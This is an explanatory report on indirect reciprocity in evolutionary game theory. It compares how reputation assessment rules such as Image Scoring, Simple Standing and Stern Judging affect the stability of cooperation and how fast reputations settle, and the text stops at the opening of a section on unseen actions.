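# How the choice of reputation assessment rule affects whether and how fast cooperation rises

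## What is an assessment rule, and what does it mean for cooperation to rise quickly?

Indirect reciprocity is a form of cooperation in which people who help others receive help in return, though not from the people they helped. It is studied in evolutionary game theory, which uses mathematics to examine how behaviours spread or die out in a population depending on how much they benefit those who adopt them. Under direct reciprocity, the same two people meet repeatedly and trade favours. *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity* (Sigmund, 2015) describes the indirect version as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours." The usual explanation for why a third party who owes nothing would help is reputation. People direct their help towards those known for helping, which makes it worthwhile to help others to earn a good reputation. Researchers have observed this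 pattern in children and adults and, according to *Indirect reciprocity with Bayesian reasoning and biases*, in some other animals, including song sparrows.

Reputation can support cooperation only if observers have some way to judge what they see. Helping a decent person is easy to judge, but refusing to help a notorious miser could be either mean or deserved. An assessment rule fixes how observers judge such cases, and different rules lead to very different amounts of cooperation.

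### The game and the two kinds of rule

Nearly all of the theory uses the donation game, which pairs two people at random and makes one the donor and the other the recipient. The donor can cooperate, paying a cost c to give the recipient a larger benefit b, or defect, doing nothing and leaving both with zero. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) uses b = 5 and c = 1 in its main simulations. With these values, a donor who plays once and cares only about their own payoff keeps the 1. But someone who has been donor once and recipient once ends up with 4 if everybody helps and 0 if nobody does. Because the population is large and the pairs are random, the recipient will hardly ever get the chance to repay the donor.

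Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, first gave each player a whole-number score that rose by one for each act of help and fell by one for each refusal. For their equations, they reduced the score to two values, good and bad, and most later work also uses two.

A full description of behaviour needs two rules. The assessment rule determines which label an observer gives a donor after seeing an action. The action rule determines whether a donor helps, given the reputations involved. This report follows Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, in calling the pair a social norm. But Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, use "social norm" for the assessment rule alone and call the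 action rule a behavioural strategy, as do many other papers.

Assessment rules are classified into orders by how much an observer has to know. A first-order rule uses only the donor's action. A second-order rule also uses the recipient's reputation, which is the minimum needed to tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. A third-order rule adds the donor's own previous reputation, so the same act can count differently for a good and a bad donor. Two actions and two possible reputations for the recipient give four situations, each labelled good or bad, so there are 16 rules up to second order. Including the donor's reputation doubles the situations to eight and raises the number of rules to 256. There are also 16 possible action rules, since a donor may look at both reputations before deciding. Sigmund combines the assessment and action rules to get 4,096 combinations and remarks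 that most of them are nonsensical.

Most research has focused on five rules, which *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (Morsky, Plotkin and Akçay, 2024) compares. The entries below are the labels a donor receives when the observer makes no mistake.

| Assessment rule | Helping the good | Refusing the good | Helping the bad | Refusing the bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
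| Simple Standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern Judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |
| Shunning | Good | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| Staying | Good | Bad | No change | No change |

The first two columns are the same for all five rules, so the rules differ only in how observers judge someone who has met a bad recipient. Image Scoring is the only first-order rule. Simple Standing, Stern Judging and Shunning are second-order. Glynatsi and colleagues write Staying as a third-order rule because an observer who leaves a donor's label unchanged has to remember what it was, though Staying is often grouped with the second-order rules. They list it with Simple Standing and Stern Judging among the leading eight, the norms that Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa found to sustain cooperation when everyone agrees on each person's reputation. Sigmund calls Simple Standing MILD and Stern Judging STERN.

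### Ann refuses Bob

Suppose that Ann, who has a good reputation, is the donor and Bob, who has a bad one, is the recipient. Ann refuses to help and keeps her 1. Ann is then randomly chosen as the recipient, and her donor is Carol, who helps only recipients with good reputations.

Ann is still good under both Simple Standing and Stern Judging, so Carol helps her and Ann receives 5. The rules differ only in what would have happened if Ann had helped Bob. She would have lost 1 under either rule. Under Simple Standing she would have stayed good, but under Stern Judging she would have become bad and Carol would have refused to help her. Refusing Bob was therefore optional under Simple Standing but required under Stern Judging if Ann was to stay good.

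Ann does worse under Image Scoring. Observers see her refuse Bob and label her bad, so Carol refuses her, and Ann loses 5 after saving only 1. Observers then label Carol bad too, because she refused Ann. Ann can recover by helping someone, but if she too helps only good people, she has to wait until she happens to meet one who needs help. Sigmund considers this one reason such conditional helpers fail under Image Scoring, because refusing a bad person serves the community but leaves the refuser worse off. Ann would have done better to help Bob, and if everyone reasons that way, Bob never suffers for his bad reputation.

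Under Shunning, Ann also becomes bad when she refuses to help Bob, but helping him would have made her bad too, because Bob is bad. When Carol meets Ann, she likewise becomes bad whether or not she helps. A bad person can become good again only by helping someone good.

Under Staying, Ann's reputation does not change. She was already good, so she remains good and Carol helps her. If she had been bad, she would have stayed bad whether or not she helped Bob.

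### Three strategies and two kinds of error

Carol is a discriminator, meaning she helps recipients with a good reputation and refuses those with a bad one. Most models pit discriminators against two simpler types: ALLC players, who always help, and ALLD players, who never do. Observers see only acts, so when an ALLD player refuses Bob, the refusal looks exactly like Ann's and earns the same good label under Simple Standing or Stern Judging. Discriminators and ALLD players act differently only when the recipient has a good reputation.

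Donors and observers can both make mistakes. A donor who means to help may fail to, through forgetfulness or lack of means, with a probability that Morsky and colleagues call e₁. The reverse error doesn't occur, because in these models nobody helps by accident. An observer may also misjudge the donor, assigning the opposite label to the one the rule prescribes, with probability e. A donor who means to help a good recipient therefore receives a good label with probability (1 − e₁)(1 − e) + e₁e. The first term covers the case where neither makes a mistake, and the second the case where the donor fails to help but the observer wrongly labels them good. If both error rates are 5%, this probability is 0.905, so roughly one well-meant act in ten leaves the donor with a bad label, even in a population where nobody has bad intentions.

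Some authors model the observer's mistake differently. In the simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, the observer misperceives the action, taking help for refusal or the reverse, and then applies the rule correctly. Under Image Scoring and Stern Judging, this has the same effect as assigning the wrong label, since the two actions earn opposite labels for each type of recipient. Under Simple Standing, however, an observer who misreads what a donor did to a bad recipient still labels the donor "good", because both actions earn that label, whereas a labelling mistake can affect a donor in any situation. Results from the two kinds of model are therefore not always comparable, even where the stated error rates match.

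### Public and private assessment

Under public assessment, everyone holds the same opinion of each person. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* likens this to a central authority that notes everyone's behaviour and assigns reputations. The more common assumption is that one observer watches each interaction and tells everyone else the verdict. Mistakes still happen, but the whole population shares them.

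Under private assessment each person forms their own opinions, which can differ, so a modeller has to keep a table of what everyone thinks of everyone else, called the image matrix. In the example of Ann and Bob, two observers, Dave and Eve, might both see Ann's refusal clearly and apply Stern Judging. If Eve thinks Bob is bad, she labels Ann good, and if Dave thinks Bob is good, he labels Ann bad. Their disagreement about Bob has led them to disagree about Ann too, though neither made an error in judging her. Under Image Scoring they would have agreed about Ann, because that rule does not use Bob's reputation.

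The word "private" has a second sense in this literature. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* (Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak, 2015) studies private interactions, meaning actions that others see only some of the time. It examines when it is advantageous to be a hypocrite, who helps good recipients in front of witnesses and nobody otherwise. Everyone in the model knows and agrees on every reputation, so assessment is public in the sense used above. From here on, "private" refers to opinions, and "unseen" refers to actions that nobody saw. A model can include both, as in the main simulations of Hilbe and colleagues, where each bystander sees a given action with probability 0.9 and keeps their own opinions.

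### How a strategy spreads

Payoffs matter in these models because people copy those who do better. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, works with a simple version. Pick one player at random to reconsider and another to serve as a model. If the model earned more in the latest game, the first player switches to the model's strategy, with a probability proportional to the difference in payoff. If the model earned the same or less, nothing changes. Fontanari shows that in a very large population this haphazard process follows the replicator equation, which Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, write for any number of strategies:

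dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (πᵢ − π̄)

Here xᵢ is the share of the population using strategy i, πᵢ is that strategy's average payoff, and π̄ is the average payoff across the whole population. A strategy's share grows if it earns more than the population average and shrinks if it earns less, at a rate proportional to its current share. A strategy that nobody uses stays at zero, so new strategies can appear only through experiment or mistake, which the equation does not include.

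With only two strategies, the share of players using one of them changes at a rate equal to the product of the two shares multiplied by the gap between their payoffs. The shares are multiplied because copying changes something only when a player of one type looks at a player of the other. Suppose discriminators earn 1 more than defectors. Their share grows at a rate of about 0.01 when it is 1% and 0.25 when it is 50%, which is about 25 times as fast. In a donation game the gap also changes, because what discriminators earn depends on how many other discriminators there are to help them.

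In Fontanari's derivation of the equation, one unit of time is the span in which as many players reconsider their strategies as there are people in the population. The rate also depends on how readily they switch, so "fast" means fast relative to how often people reconsider. How players copy also matters. Hofbauer and Sigmund point out that if players always copy anyone who does better, however slightly, a strategy grows when it beats the median payoff, not the mean. In small populations, chance also matters. Hilbe and colleagues simulate 50 players who sometimes copy a neighbour with a lower payoff. The natural measure there is the fixation probability, the chance that a single newcomer's strategy takes over the whole population, which is 1 in 50 for a newcomer with no advantage.

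### Four speeds

Cooperation can rise quickly under a rule in at least four senses, and the same rule may be fast in one sense and slow in another.

Cooperation can rise even while everyone's strategy stays fixed, because reputations take time to settle. Suppose a population consists of discriminators who use Simple Standing, share their reputations and make no errors, and a false rumour has given half of them a bad reputation. At first, about half of all encounters end in help. But under this rule a discriminator earns a good reputation both by helping the good and by refusing the bad, so once everyone has been a donor, everyone is good and everyone helps. Cooperation has then roughly doubled without anyone changing strategy. Most models assume that reputations settle before anyone considers copying another player's strategy. Morsky and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that players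 cannot tell what a strategy is worth until the reputations it produces have levelled off. But the assumption is not safe in every model. In one of Nowak and Sigmund's original simulations, a player took part in an average of 2.5 interactions in a lifetime, which leaves reputations little time to settle.

Disagreements about reputation arise only under private assessment, and they can take time to resolve. Hilbe and colleagues start from a population in which everyone thinks well of everyone, except that one player thinks one other player is bad. They then ask whether the population returns to full agreement and how long that takes. This recovery time is different from the time the overall share of good opinions takes to settle, because that share can stay constant while people still disagree about who is good.

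The replicator equation describes how strategies spread, with time measured in occasions for copying rather than acts of help. The speed can be negative, because when discriminators are too few to give one another much help, defectors may earn more, and imitation then reduces cooperation. A figure for how fast discriminators spread is of little use without their starting share.

Assessment rules can themselves spread, when people who judge by one rule start to judge by another. Sigmund stresses that the classic stability results do not cover this case, because they show only that no other action rule can invade when the whole population judges by one assessment rule. Once two assessment rules are in use, a person can be good by one and bad by the other, so Sigmund uses a second pair of words, "nice" and "nasty", to keep the verdicts apart. Assessment rules can also compete through groups.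 *Stern-Judging* describes tribes whose members all share one norm. Selection acts on more than one level, so a norm's success depends both on how its tribe fares and on who prospers within the tribe.

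## Which rules sustain cooperation when everyone shares the same reputations?

The theory began with public assessment, which is easier to analyse because there are no disagreements to track. For a rule to sustain cooperation, most people must help most of the time when everyone follows it, and a newcomer who acts differently must earn less than the rest. Image Scoring, the rule that started this line of research, has trouble meeting the second condition.

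### Image Scoring rises and falls

Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players, each with a score from −5 to +5 that everyone could see. Each player's strategy was a whole number k, from −5 (always help) to 6 (never help), and the player helped anyone whose score was at least k. Players in every generation started with a score of 0. Helping lowered the helper's payoff by 0.1 and raised the recipient's by 1. After 125 random encounters, players left offspring in proportion to their payoffs, and the offspring formed the next generation. Starting from a random mix of strategies, the population took 166 generations to settle entirely on k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps players with no history.

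That run had no mutation. When each offspring had a 1 in 1,000 chance of adopting a random strategy, and each generation had 300 encounters, cooperation repeatedly rose and collapsed. Discriminating players displaced the defectors. With hardly any defectors left to refuse, unconditional helpers did just as well as discriminators, and their numbers drifted upwards by chance. Once there were enough of them, defectors could exploit their help and spread again, until discriminators displaced them. Cooperation lasted much longer when Nowak and Sigmund left out the unconditional helpers. They also found that cooperation is more stable when defectors try to invade often, because drift has less time to reduce the number of discriminators between attempts.

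Discriminators also need to know enough recipients' reputations. In the simplified model with two scores, a discriminator knows a recipient's score with probability q, and discriminators can hold out against defectors only if q > c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, they must know the scores of more than one recipient in five. This is harder in large groups. In further simulations, about ten random onlookers saw each act and each player kept their own record of the scores, so assessment was no longer public. Cooperative strategies made up, on average, 90% of a population of 20, 47% of a population of 50 and 18% of a population of 100.

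### The cost of refusing

Under Image Scoring, a person who refuses to help someone with a bad reputation loses their own good reputation, as Ann did when she refused Bob in the previous section. Nowak and Sigmund had noticed this weakness, and in 2001 Olof Leimar and Peter Hammerstein objected that self-interested donors would ignore the recipient's score, which would allow defectors to prosper.

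In some of Nowak and Sigmund's own simulations, when donors considered both their own score and the recipient's, they helped in 55% to 80% of interactions, depending on the version, compared with less than 0.1% when they considered only their own. A good score is worth having only if some donors consider the recipient's score, and under Image Scoring those donors are worse off for doing so.

Mistakes make the problem worse. If discriminators all start with good reputations and make no mistakes, none of them has to refuse anyone. But one failed attempt to help gives the donor a bad reputation, whoever refuses that donor next gets one too, and the bad reputation spreads through players who only followed their strategy. ALLC players avoid this because they never refuse on purpose. Karthik Panchanathan and Robert Boyd showed in *A tale of two defectors* that Image Scoring can no longer support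 indirect reciprocity once the model includes errors. Cooperation is stable if players judge by standing, meaning that a justified refusal does not harm the refuser's reputation, but this requires observers to know more than what the donor did.

Brandt and Sigmund (2005), in *Indirect Reciprocity, Image-Scoring and Moral Hazard*, defended the simpler rule with a model in which a player's social network develops over time, so discriminators know few reputations at first and more later. *Indirect Reciprocity under Incomplete Observation* describes these discriminators as "trustful", meaning they help people they know nothing about. A mixture of discriminators and ALLC players can then be stable and keep defectors out. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, the two kinds of helper earned the same once the defectors had gone, so their proportions drifted at random, and a drift towards ALLC let defectors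 back in. In the 2005 model, selection prevents this drift by keeping the proportions stable.

This result refutes the claim that cooperation can never be stable when observers look only at what a donor did, but it only partly supports Image Scoring. Discriminators still lose their good reputation when they refuse to help a bad person, and the stable population always includes some people who never discriminate. The result also depends on knowledge growing during a player's life.

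Another response is to let donors choose whom to help. In most models, recipients are assigned at random, so a donor can avoid helping a bad person only by publicly refusing. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, let each donor give to anyone in the group or to no one. Donors could then avoid defectors and still be seen helping someone. Random pairing produced the familiar cycles under Image Scoring, while partner choice produced almost maximal cooperation.

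### The search through 4,096 norms

In papers published in 2004 and 2006, Ohtsuki and Iwasa kept random pairing and looked for better rules. There are 256 third-order assessment rules, each with eight labels, and 16 action rules. Combining them gives 4,096 social norms, few enough to check every one.

A norm sustains cooperation if it meets two conditions. When everybody follows it, the cooperation rate must approach 100% as errors become rare. A rare player who uses any of the 15 other action rules must also earn less than the rest. Players with a different assessment rule don't need testing, because everyone shares the same reputations and one dissenting judge has no influence on them.

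Eight norms, known as the leading eight, pass whenever b is greater than c. Glynatsi and colleagues describe what these norms have in common. A good donor helps good recipients and refuses bad ones, and stays good in both cases. Anyone who refuses a good recipient becomes bad. A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient.

These principles fix five of the eight labels. Each of the other three can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 norms. The table lists these three labels for each norm, along with the action the norm prescribes when a bad donor meets a bad recipient.

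| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | Bad donor's action towards bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (Standing) | Good | Good | Bad | Help |
| L2 (Consistent Standing) | Bad | Good | Bad | Help |
| L3 (Simple Standing) | Good | Good | Good | Refuse |
| L4 | Good | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L5 | Bad | Good | Good | Refuse |
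| L6 (Stern Judging) | Bad | Bad | Good | Refuse |
| L7 (Staying) | Good | Bad | Bad | Refuse |
| L8 (Judging) | Bad | Bad | Bad | Refuse |

The last column follows from the two before it, because a bad donor has a reason to help a bad recipient only if helping earns a good label and refusing earns a bad one, as under L1 and L2. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are the only second-order rules in the table, since under every other norm at least one label depends on the donor's previous reputation. Image Scoring and Shunning are not in the table because under both, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient becomes bad.

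Sixteen more norms sustain cooperation if the benefit of being helped, b, is more than twice the cost of helping, c. They differ from the leading eight in that a bad donor refuses to help a good recipient and still becomes good. A bad reputation is then a weaker penalty, because the donor recovers without bearing the cost of helping, so the benefit has to be larger to keep people cooperating.

### What makes a norm stable

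The search shows which norms pass when errors are very rare. Glynatsi and colleagues derived conditions that hold at any error rate, by working out what a good name is worth. Call this value V, the extra payoff over the long run that a player can expect from being good now and not bad. A donor gains by helping if

[P(good label if they help) − P(good label if they refuse)] × V > c

and gains by refusing if the left side is smaller than c. A norm is stable exactly when its action rule picks the better action for all four pairs of reputations.

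For second-order rules with discriminators, V is b. A player's label lasts until their next turn as donor. Each round is equally likely to make them donor or recipient, so on average they are a recipient once before that turn. A good label then brings them b, and a bad label brings nothing. Dividing the condition by b gives a threshold of c/b. Helping a good recipient must raise the donor's chance of a good label by more than c/b. Helping a bad recipient must raise it by less than c/b, or donors would do better to help.

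With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.2. The table shows how much helping raises the chance of a good label under four rules when observers assign the wrong label 5% of the time.

| Assessment rule | Good recipient (must be above 0.2) | Bad recipient (must be below 0.2) | Are discriminators stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.9 | 0.9 | No |
| Simple Standing | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
| Shunning | 0.9 | 0 | Yes |
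| Stern Judging | 0.9 | −0.9 | Yes |

This result illustrates Leimar and Hammerstein's objection that, under Image Scoring, helping a bad person improves a player's reputation as much as helping a good one, so if one is worthwhile, the other is too. This is true for any ratio of b to c. A softer version called Generous Scoring, in which observers forgive some refusals at random, comes closest to being an exception. If observers forgive exactly the right share, which is 80% at b/c = 5 without errors, players do equally well by helping or refusing. Discriminators then do only as well as everyone else, so other strategies can drift into the population.

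Shunning passes the stability test but isn't among the leading eight because it produces too little cooperation. Suppose that a share g of the population is good and the only errors are wrong labels, which occur with probability e. A discriminator is labeled good with probability 1 − e after meeting a good recipient, and with probability e after meeting a bad one. The share of good players stops changing when g = g(1 − e) + (1 − g)e, which requires g = 1/2. However rare the errors are, half the population is eventually bad, and half of all encounters end in a refusal. Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a discriminator's intended action always earns a good label, so the share of good players is 1 − e.

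Other errors tighten the conditions. Let e₁ be the chance that a donor fails to help as intended, as before, and d the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help, perhaps because the donor deceives them. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are both stable if and only if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2e)(1 − e₁)(1 − d)]

If all three error rates are 10%, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must exceed about 1.54 to sustain cooperation, so a ratio of 5 is well above the threshold. If the only errors are wrong labels, a ratio of 5 is enough as long as observers assign the wrong label less than 40% of the time.

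Simple Standing and Stern Judging are stable under the same condition, but Stern Judging usually does better in evolutionary simulations. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that this is because deviants lose more under Stern Judging. With b = 5, c = 1 and 5% of labels wrong, a player who helps a bad recipient loses only the cost of 1 under Simple Standing. Under Stern Judging, the player also loses a good reputation with an expected value of 4.5, for a total loss of 5.5. Both losses are large enough to make the norm stable, but selection against unconditional helpers, who allow defectors to return, is much stronger under Stern Judging. Deviants also fell further behind under Stern Judging when Glynatsi and colleagues averaged over all 15 alternative action rules.

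Staying tolerates the most errors. Under this rule, a bad person who meets another bad person remains bad whatever they do. Bad reputations therefore last longer, so people lose more by getting one. When 10% of labels are wrong and there are no other errors, the minimum b/c that sustains cooperation, according to the formulas, is about 1.14 under Staying and 1.25 under Simple Standing and Stern Judging.

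ALLD (always defect) is also stable under every assessment rule. When nobody else helps, a good reputation brings no benefit, so a player who helps gives something up and gets nothing in return. The leading eight can therefore protect cooperation once it is common, but their stability doesn't explain how a population of defectors would start to cooperate.

### Does a longer memory help?

A stability test also covers only one kind of newcomer at a time, whereas a real population may contain many strategies at once. Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2018) simulated such populations in *Social norm complexity and past reputations in the evolution of cooperation*, and also allowed longer memories. Their fourth-order rules use the recipient's previous reputation as well as the current one, which makes 2¹⁶ = 65,536 assessment rules and 256 action rules.

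For each assessment rule, 50 players started with random action rules and copied others who earned more. When reconsidering their action rule, players instead picked one at random one time in 50. Helping cost the donor 1 and gave the recipient 5. Donors who meant to help failed 1% of the time, and observers assigned the wrong label 1% of the time. Players also misremembered someone's public reputation 1% of the time, so opinions were not quite fully shared. The outcome was the share of all interactions in the simulation that ended in help.

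About 0.2% of the fourth-order rules (roughly 130) produced more than 90% cooperation, compared with about 2% of the 256 third-order rules (five). Stern Judging produced more than 90% cooperation in both settings. Simple Standing did well when players could use only third-order strategies, but it no longer supported cooperation once they could use fourth-order ones.

Santos and colleagues found that the successful rules share a pattern. Observers label donors good for helping someone who is good now and was good before, and bad for refusing such a person. A good donor stays good by refusing someone who was bad both times, and becomes bad by helping them. Only four of the leading eight fit this pattern, L2, L5, L6 and L8, because they label a good donor bad for helping a bad recipient (see the table of norms). Simple Standing doesn't fit because it lets people help defectors without harming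 their own reputations. This leniency seems to matter more when people have more strategies to choose from.

They also measured each rule's complexity by counting the conditions in the shortest logical formula that expresses it. Image Scoring has one condition (the donor helped). Simple Standing has two (the donor helped, or the recipient was bad). Stern Judging has four (the donor helped and the recipient was good, or the donor refused and the recipient was bad). The most complex rules have 32. Stern Judging produced more cooperation than any simpler rule, and none of the more complex rules did better.

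Because thinking may take effort, players in some simulations paid a fee for each condition in their action rule, equal to a tenth of the cost of helping. A discriminator checks only whether the recipient is good, so it pays very little. The fee reduced cooperation most under the fourth-order rules, which stopped promoting it, while Stern Judging kept its rank. Santos and colleagues report similar results for other population sizes, error rates and ratios of b to c. In all of these simulations, the researchers set the assessment rule, so the results show how people behave under Stern Judging but not whether they would adopt it.

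### Image Scoring among neighbours

Image Scoring remains attractive because it is easy for observers to apply, and some experiments suggest that people do judge this way. Kawakatsu, Murase and colleagues (2026), in *A model of local and global reciprocity*, found a way to protect it without adding conditions to the rule. Their players live in small neighbourhoods within a very large population. A fixed share of games is between neighbours, and the rest are between strangers. Players remember what their neighbours did and play tit-for-tat with them, helping a neighbour who helped in that neighbour's latest local game and refusing one who didn't. With strangers, they act as discriminators and go by public reputation. Observers judge every action by Image Scoring, whether local or not.

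An ALLC newcomer gains from games with strangers, for the reason Leimar and Hammerstein gave, but its neighbours gain too. They earn good reputations by returning the newcomer's help, so strangers help them, while they still refuse strangers with bad reputations. If enough games are local, the neighbours earn more than the newcomer. An ALLD newcomer instead sets off refusals that spread through the neighbourhood until nobody there helps a neighbour, and everyone's public reputation suffers. The neighbours can make up for this only through games with strangers, so local games must not be too common.

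Neither newcomer therefore succeeds when the share of local games is in a middle range. For neighbourhoods of two, Kawakatsu and colleagues prove that this range exists exactly when b/c > 1/[(1 − 2e)(1 − e₁)]. The same condition makes Simple Standing and Stern Judging stable when observers never mistake a refusal for help. With b = 3, c = 1 and both error rates at 10%, their equations give a range of roughly 42% to 54% local games. The range can disappear in larger neighbourhoods.

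A strategy can resist newcomers and still produce little cooperation. In this model nobody helps by accident, so a single error between two tit-for-tat neighbours ends their cooperation for good. For pairs of neighbours, with half of the games local and both error rates at 1.25%, solving the equations gives a cooperation rate of about 1%. Under the same conditions, cooperation reaches about 95% with a more forgiving strategy, which refuses a neighbour only if the neighbour refused last time and also has a bad public reputation. Kawakatsu and colleagues found that when errors are rare, this strategy can also resist both ALLC and ALLD for some balance of local and public games. When both error rates are 20%, it can do so in neighbourhoods of three but not in neighbourhoods of two.

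The test of resistance also compares a newcomer's payoff only with those of their neighbours, because it assumes that people copy only their neighbours. A tit-for-tat discriminator can still earn more by switching to ALLC, so the strategy is not a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. The switch fails to spread only because it raises the neighbours' payoffs even more. It might spread if people could also copy successful strangers.

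## How quickly do reputations settle under each rule?

The stability results for public assessment describe populations whose reputations have already stopped changing. Populations get there almost at once under some rules and take many rounds under others. Morsky and colleagues modeled how reputations change using differential equations and proved that under each of the five standard rules, reputations converge to a single steady level, whether assessment is public or private. They don't report how long this takes. The times and levels below come from putting error rates into their equations for public assessment.

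### The equation for one rule

Suppose everyone is a discriminator, observers judge by Simple Standing, and a share g of the population has a good reputation. Each person acts as donor once per unit of time on average, and observers reassess them each time.

A donor meets a good recipient with probability g and means to help. Observers then label the donor good with the probability given earlier, (1 − e₁)(1 − e) + e₁e, or ε for short. With probability 1 − g the donor meets a bad recipient and refuses. Simple Standing counts that refusal as good, so the donor gets a good label with probability 1 − e. Altogether the chance of a good label is

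P = εg + (1 − e)(1 − g)

The share g rises when a bad person gets a good label, which happens at rate (1 − g)P, and falls when a good person gets a bad one, at rate g(1 − P). The difference between the two is P − g, so

dg/dt = εg + (1 − e)(1 − g) − g

If both error rates are 0.02, ε is 0.9608 and the equation becomes dg/dt = 0.98 − 1.0192g. The share stops changing at 0.98/1.0192, or about 0.96. The equation's eigenvalue is −1.0192. Because it is negative, any gap between g and that level closes, at a rate of 1.0192 times the gap's current size. From here on, "settling time" means the time the gap takes to shrink to about 37% of its initial size, which here is 1/1.0192 ≈ 0.98 units of time. After three settling times, about 5% of the gap is left.

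A population that also contains ALLC and ALLD players requires three equations, one for the share of good players within each strategy, so there are three eigenvalues. Under every rule but Staying, two of them are exactly −1. These two describe deviations that leave the overall share of good players unchanged, such as discriminators having too many good labels and defectors too few. Such deviations fade within about one reassessment. The third eigenvalue governs the overall share and differs between rules.

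### Fast rules and slow rules

The table gives the settled share of good reputations, followed by the settling time in reassessments per person, for three populations. Both error rates are 0.02 throughout.

| Assessment rule | All discriminators | All ALLC | 90% ALLD, 10% discriminators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image Scoring | 0.34; 17 | 0.96; 1.0 | 0.02; 1.1 |
| Shunning | 0.34; 17 | 0.34; 17 | 0.02; 1.1 |
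| Simple Standing | 0.96; 1.0 | 0.96; 1.0 | 0.53; 0.5 |
| Stern Judging | 0.96; 1.0 | 0.50; 13 | 0.53; 0.5 |
| Staying | 0.96; 1.0 | 0.96; 1.0 | 0.11; 8.8 |

The figures for Stern Judging follow the matrix that Morsky and colleagues use in their stability proof. This matrix agrees with the paper's definition of the rule, but the printed equations contradict the matrix by giving all three strategies the same chance of a good label.

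Reputations settle slowly among discriminators under Image Scoring because, errors aside, donors take on the recipient's label, becoming good after helping a good recipient and bad after refusing a bad one. This copying doesn't change the share of good labels, so the share shifts only through errors. A donor who meets a good recipient ends up bad with probability 0.0392, and one who meets a bad recipient ends up good with probability 0.02. These probabilities sum to 0.0592, the size of the eigenvalue, whose reciprocal is about 17. Shunning has the same effect on discriminators, since it also labels them bad after they meet a bad recipient.

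It follows that rarer mistakes make these two rules slower. With both error rates at 1% the settling time is about 34 reassessments, and at 0.1% it is about 330. The level hardly moves. It stays near one third because a good label can be lost in two ways, through a failed attempt to help or a wrong verdict, while a bad label can be lost only through a wrong verdict. (With wrong verdicts alone the level is one half, as in the earlier calculation for Shunning.)

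Under Simple Standing and Stern Judging, a discriminator's intended action always earns a good label. The new label therefore depends very little on how many people are currently good, and a single reassessment removes nearly all the influence of earlier reputations. Under Stern Judging, however, this holds only while people discriminate. ALLC players get a bad label for helping bad recipients, so in a population of only ALLC players, the share of good reputations falls to one half over about 13 reassessments.

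Under Staying, the equation for a population of discriminators is dg/dt = g(ε − g). The factor g appears because a donor's label can change only when the recipient is good. Close to the steady level, nearly everyone is good and labels update quickly. When few people are good, labels rarely change, and when nobody is good, they never change. This second equilibrium is unstable, since a single good person is enough to start the recovery. Starting from 1% good, discriminators need about 4.8 turns each as donor to reach 50% under Staying, compared with 0.7 under Simple Standing. With 90% defectors, the settling time under Staying is nearly nine turns, so the rule is slow in the conditions where a minority of discriminators would have to get started.

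When reputations settle slowly, early results can also make a rule look better than it is. If everyone in a population of discriminators starts with a good reputation under Image Scoring, they help in about 82% of encounters over their first ten turns as donor, but in 33% once reputations have settled.

### Do reputations settle before strategies change?

Models still commonly assume that reputations settle before anyone copies another player's strategy. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyping by strategy standing diversifies cooperation patterns in indirect reciprocity*, adopt this assumption as standard. *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) extends it to the assessment rules, so that games are played and reputations updated quickly, while strategies and rules both change slowly.

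Morsky and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable if people interact many times in a lifetime or rarely reconsider their strategy. They add that it lets a model count the full effect of a strategy on its user's reputation, not just the part that has shown up so far. It also makes the mathematics manageable, because a modeller can treat the mix of strategies as constant while solving for reputations.

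Whether agents interact enough times for reputations to settle depends on the rule. In *Indirect Reciprocity and the Evolution of Prejudicial Groups*, 100 agents play 5,000 donation games per generation, so each is the donor about 50 times. That would be ample for Simple Standing. For Image Scoring among discriminators with 2% errors, it is about three settling times, so roughly 5% of the initial gap from the settled level would remain. With 0.1% errors, 86% of the gap would remain, and payoffs calculated from the settled level would describe a state the population never reaches. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulation with 2.5 interactions per lifetime, half of them as donor, more than a quarter of the gap would remain even under a rule with a settling time of one reassessment.

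The settled level can underestimate or overestimate how well newcomers do, depending on the reputation they start with. Under Image Scoring, newcomers with a good initial reputation do better than the settled level because bad labels have had little time to spread. Under any of the leading eight, starting with a bad reputation leaves newcomers below the settled level, at least until somebody has seen them act.

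A different problem arises if reputations can settle at more than one level. Morsky and colleagues mention unpublished work in which third-order rules produce two stable levels. In that case the mix of strategies no longer determines the payoffs, because two populations with the same mix can have different reputations depending on their history.

Under public assessment, the share of good players can have two stable levels only if the population uses a mixture of strategies, as it does when one strategy is spreading at the expense of another. For a population in which everyone uses the same strategy, Wei and colleagues write the rate of change in this share, under any third-order rule, as a quadratic in the share itself. As long as observers sometimes assign the wrong label, the rate is positive when nobody is good and negative when everybody is. A quadratic with those signs at the two ends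 crosses zero exactly once in between, so there is only one steady level, and the population reaches it from any starting point.

### When nobody sees the act

So far, donors have received a new label after every turn, but in practice many actions go unseen. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, show that whether this weakens reputation depends on which piece of information is missing.

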